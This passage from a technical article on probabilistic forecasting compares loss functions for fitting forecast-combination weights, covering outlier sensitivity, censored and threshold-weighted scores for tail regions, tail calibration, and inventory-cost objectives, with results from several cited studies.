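Suppose forecast A is always normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and forecast B is always normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Fifty outcomes behave exactly like draws from a pool with a weight of 0.8 on A, and then one outcome lands at 6. For comparison, suppose someone fits the standard deviation of a single normal forecast to fifty outcomes that behave exactly like standard normal draws, and again one more lands at 6:

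| Fitted quantity | Before the outlier | After it, log score | After it, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation of a single forecast | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.04 |

The outlier moves the weight about equally under both losses, because the components are fixed and it can only shift weight from the narrow one to the wide one. Its effect on the fitted standard deviation depends heavily on the loss. Under the log score, the fitted variance is the average squared outcome, (50 + 36)/51 = 1.69, and moving the outlier from 6 to 10 would raise it to 2.94. Under the CRPS, the same move would barely change the fitted standard deviation.

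Sensitivity to outliers is a bigger concern when the combination formula also corrects the spread, or when the components and weights are fitted together. The log score of a pool is most sensitive when one component has nearly all the weight, because an outcome to which that component gave almost no probability then has a very large effect on the estimates.

### Temperature forecasts fitted with both losses

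In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) compared the two losses on temperature forecasts up to four days ahead for 11 places in central Europe. They fitted 311 regressions, each turning the mean and spread of 50 weather model runs into one predictive distribution. These are single models, so the results concern forecast spread, not pool weights.

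With normal distributions, the log score gave wider forecasts than the CRPS. In one-day-ahead forecasts at an Alpine site, too many outcomes fell in the middle of the forecast distributions under both losses. The excess was smaller under the CRPS, but its narrower forecasts left too many outcomes in the far tails. At some lead times, the 90% intervals contained too many outcomes under the log score and too few under the CRPS.

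The heavier-tailed Student's t distribution nearly removed the difference. It also improved the log score in 97% of the regressions fitted with the log score and in 93% of those fitted with the CRPS. In a simulation where the assumed distribution was correct, both losses recovered the true coefficients, and the log-score estimates varied slightly less.

Gebetsberger and colleagues treat a gap between the two sets of estimates as a sign that the distribution has the wrong shape, and they do not recommend one loss over the other. The same interpretation fits the sea-level pressure forecasts from the first section, where the two losses also gave different estimates of the spread.

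### Emphasising a region without breaking propriety

A bank cares most about large losses and a flood planner about high water. But the log score is no longer proper if it is summed over only the outcomes in the region of interest.

Suppose 10% of outcomes fall in the region. Forecast A gives the region its correct probability of 0.1, forecast B gives it 0.3, and both have the right shape inside it. B's density is then three times A's at every outcome that counts, so the fitted pool gives B all the weight, even though B overstates the region's probability threefold. B assigns too little probability outside the region, but this would count against it only at outcomes there, and those are discarded.

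Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, give a more realistic example. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have variance 1, has a higher density than the standard normal below about −2.5. If the region lies below that point, the t distribution has the higher sum over the region even when the outcomes are normal.

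Their remedy, which they published in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (2011), keeps every outcome but ignores where exactly it fell outside the region. The censored score is

−log f(y) if the outcome y is in the region

−log P(outside) if it is not

where P(outside) is the probability that the forecast gave to all values outside the region. In the example, apart from a term that both forecasts share, the expected score is 0.33 for A and 0.44 for B, so A now gets all the weight.

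Diks and colleagues also propose a conditional score, which divides the density in the region by the forecast probability of the region and ignores outcomes outside it. It is proper, but it evaluates only the shape of the density inside the region, so A and B would tie. The censored score performed better in all their simulations.

For a linear pool, the censored score is as easy to minimise as the log score. When an outcome falls outside the region, we replace each component's density with the probability that component assigns to values outside the region. The loss is still minus the logarithm of a weighted average, so it is convex and the same updating method works.

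The CRPS has a similar version, which multiplies the squared gap at each threshold x by a weight u(x), for example 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, before summing over thresholds. This threshold-weighted CRPS remains quadratic in the pool weights. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) also describes choices of u(x) that rise smoothly around a threshold instead of jumping. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Punder, Diks and colleagues give a general method for other scores, which censors the forecast distribution and then applies the original score.

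### Pools fitted to the lower tail of stock returns

Opschoor, van Dijk and van der Wel (2017), in *Combining density forecasts using focused scoring rules*, fitted pool weights using the censored score. Their first example has an exact answer. The true distribution joins the left half of a normal with standard deviation 2 to the right half of a normal with standard deviation 1, both centred at zero. The components are the two full normals.

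Minimising the log score gives the wide normal a weight of two thirds, while minimising the censored score for the lowest 15% of outcomes gives it all the weight. The censored score raises the pool's probability of that lower tail from 8% to 11%, closer to the true 15%, but makes the upper tail less accurate. The true probability of a value above 2.43 is 0.5%, but the pool gives it 8% when fitted with the log score and 11% when fitted with the censored score.

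The main test used daily returns on four stock indexes, from the United States, Britain and Japan, between 2000 and 2013. It combined 18 volatility models, with weights refitted each day on the latest 750 forecasts. The region was the lowest 15% or 25% of returns, so about 112 or 187 of the 750 outcomes fell in it.

The comparison used a procedure that keeps every method that is not significantly worse than the best. Under the censored score, it kept the censored-score weights for all four indexes and both regions. It eliminated the log-score weights for the two American indexes but kept them for the British and Japanese ones. It kept equal weights in only one of the eight cases. The censored-score weights also improved forecasts of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on one day in a hundred.

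Focusing on the tail seems to have done little harm elsewhere, because the procedure also kept the censored-score weights in all eight cases when the forecasts were evaluated with the ordinary log score. Weights based on each model's own past log score were also competitive, so the study doesn't show that good tail forecasts require a focused score. Fitting with the threshold-weighted CRPS brought no such benefit. When Opschoor and colleagues used this score for evaluation, they found no significant differences between any of the methods.

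*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) also gives reason for caution, citing simulations in which weighted scores brought no systematic improvement when both densities being compared were misspecified. Those simulations concern choosing between two forecasts, but the same difficulty arises when fitting weights to misspecified components.

### Calibration in the tail

A forecast can be calibrated overall and still be unreliable for extreme outcomes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, call a forecast tail calibrated above a threshold t if it meets two conditions:

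- outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts imply on average;
- among the outcomes above t, the forecast distribution for values above t has a uniform PIT.

One experiment tested several losses on a pool of two forecasts. The outcome is normal with variance 1, and its mean changes from date to date. Both forecasters know the mean. The first forecast is an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. It is calibrated overall but not in the upper tail. The second forecast is correct above the mean but too wide below it, so it is calibrated in the upper tail but not overall.

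With 100,000 outcomes, minimising the log score gives the first forecaster a weight of 0.72, and the resulting pool is calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. Its average log score is 1.52, better than the 1.53 and 1.58 of the two forecasts alone. Adding a penalty for overall miscalibration moves the weight towards 1. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration, or a censored score for outcomes above the threshold, moves it towards 0. A stronger penalty moves the weight further.

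Both the censored score and the threshold-weighted CRPS are insensitive to the shape of the forecast outside the region. If two components differ only there, these scores may not determine how to divide the weight between them. Wessel and colleagues therefore add the focused score to the ordinary one:

CRPS + γ × threshold-weighted CRPS

This equals a CRPS that weights thresholds in the region 1 + γ times as heavily as the others, so it is strictly proper whenever the CRPS is.

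They also applied these losses to single models of wind speed at 124 British weather stations, three days ahead, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second. About one observation in 40 exceeded it. For the simplest model with γ = 5, these are the changes compared with fitting by the CRPS alone:

| Added to the CRPS | CRPS | Overall miscalibration | Tail miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.1% worse | 14% worse | 45% better |
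| Penalty for tail miscalibration | 4.8% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |

The threshold-weighted CRPS achieved most of the improvement in the tail with hardly any loss of accuracy. The percentages for overall miscalibration look worse than they are, because the original model had little miscalibration to begin with.

Wessel and colleagues also trained a neural network 100 times on the same data, minimising the CRPS each time and changing only the random elements of the training. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS but very different calibration above the threshold. A good average CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a model forecasts extreme outcomes reliably, and anyone who needs reliable forecasts of them should check calibration in the tail separately.

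### Fitting to several objectives at once

When a forecast feeds directly into a decision, the cost of that decision can serve as the loss. In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) study a shop that must choose its stock before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs c. The best stock level is the c/(1 + c) quantile of demand, which is the 95% quantile when c = 19. The cost equals (1 + c) times the quantile loss at level c/(1 + c).

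One study combined four methods for forecasting counts in a linear pool and compared several ways of fitting the weights. The first minimises the version of the CRPS for whole numbers, the second minimises inventory cost, and the third uses both objectives. The third approach finds the sets of weights for which neither objective can be improved without worsening the other. It then rescales both objectives to run from 0 to 1 and picks the weights that bring them closest to zero. A fourth version replaces the cost with separate objectives for leftover stock and missing units.

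The first dataset covers daily sales of 28,903 product series at Walmart, with 56 days for fitting the weights and 28 for evaluation. The second covers monthly demand for 5,000 spare parts of the Royal Air Force, with six months for each purpose. These are the results for c = 19:

| Weights fitted by | Walmart, CRPS | Walmart, cost | Spare parts, CRPS | Spare parts, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.161 | 124.9 | 1.536 | 132.5 |
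| Cost | 1.751 | 121.6 | 1.810 | 135.9 |
| CRPS and cost | 1.135 | 122.3 | 1.577 | 134.4 |
| CRPS, leftover stock and missing units | 1.123 | 121.9 | 1.571 | 134.2 |
| Equal weights | 1.186 | 124.5 | 1.685 | 132.7 |

For Walmart, fitting the weights by cost reduced the cost by 2.6% compared with fitting them by the CRPS, but it made the CRPS 51% worse. The cost depends on a single quantile, so minimising it does not ensure that the rest of the distribution is accurate. Using both objectives kept most of the saving and gave a lower CRPS than fitting by the CRPS alone. The lower CRPS would be impossible on the outcomes used for fitting, so either the second objective made the weights less noisy or demand changed between the fitting and evaluation periods.

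For the spare parts, fitting by cost gave the highest cost of all the combinations. Six months of data contain on average only 0.3 outcomes above a correct 95% quantile, so it is almost impossible to tell from the past cost which weights estimate that quantile well. With c = 4, where the 80% quantile matters, fitting by cost gave a cost of 32.2, against 36.2 for fitting by the CRPS. The best single method had a lower cost than either, at 30.8.

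Wang, Kang and colleagues prefer the combinations with several objectives because they rank well on average over four measures: the CRPS, the cost, leftover stock and missing units. That ranking counts leftover stock and missing units twice, since the cost is calculated from them. The method also needs a slow heuristic search, because the cost has steps and many local minima when demand is a whole number. A small change in the weights then often leaves the stock level unchanged, but sometimes moves it by a whole unit.

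A user who needs a whole distribution, but for whom errors in one direction do more harm, can also build that asymmetry into the scoring rule, as Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2023) do in *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*.

### Making the choice

The choice of loss function depends first on how the forecast will be used. If a single quantile determines the decision, quantile loss at that level is the natural candidate. If many people will use the forecast for different decisions, a strictly proper score for the whole distribution is safer, because weights chosen for one quantile can make the others less accurate, as the Walmart results show.

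The next step is to count the outcomes that are informative about the chosen loss, which for a tail score are mainly those in the tail. Fitting with a focused score worked for stock indexes with more than 100 tail outcomes, gave mixed results in simulations with about five, and failed for spare parts with less than one. No study establishes a minimum, but with only a handful of tail outcomes it makes sense to fit with a score for the whole distribution, or to add the focused score to it with a modest γ. Later outcomes not used in the fitting can then help to choose γ.

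The form of the forecasts often settles the matter:

| Each component issues | Convenient losses for the weights | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | Squared error, absolute error, quantile loss | Regression |
| A density | Log score, censored score | Repeated updates |
| A sample of values | CRPS, threshold-weighted CRPS, energy score for vectors | Quadratic programme |
| A set of quantiles | Quantile loss at the published levels | Linear programme |

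A forecast can be converted from one form into another, but the conversion adds assumptions. For instance, getting a density from a sample of 20 values requires a choice of how to smooth it, and in the tails the log score then depends mostly on that choice. Samples have the practical advantage that software can evaluate a weighted score for any weight function. According to *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes an extension of a widely used R package, this is generally not possible for forecasts given as parametric distributions.

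When extreme values may be recording errors, the CRPS limits how much they can distort the fitted spread. But a real crash or flood may be the most important observation in the record, and a user who would suffer badly from treating such an event as almost impossible has good reason to prefer the log score.

Fitting the weights again with a second loss is a useful check on any choice. If the two sets of weights are close, the choice hardly matters, and the loss that is easiest to compute will do. If they differ, the difference may be due to noise. Resampling blocks of past dates and refitting both sets of weights each time shows whether the difference persists.

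A persistent difference suggests that the combination formula is misspecified. Improving the formula may then help more than continuing to search for the right loss, as using the Student's t distribution did for the temperature forecasts. A pool might need a heavier-tailed component or a parameter for its spread. If no such change is available, the loss that matches the purpose is the better choice, provided the record contains enough relevant outcomes.

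The comparison should also cover the losses, because different weights can give almost the same loss. For the two weather forecasters, the permanent excess in Brier score from fitting the weights with the log score is less than 2% of the expected Brier score.
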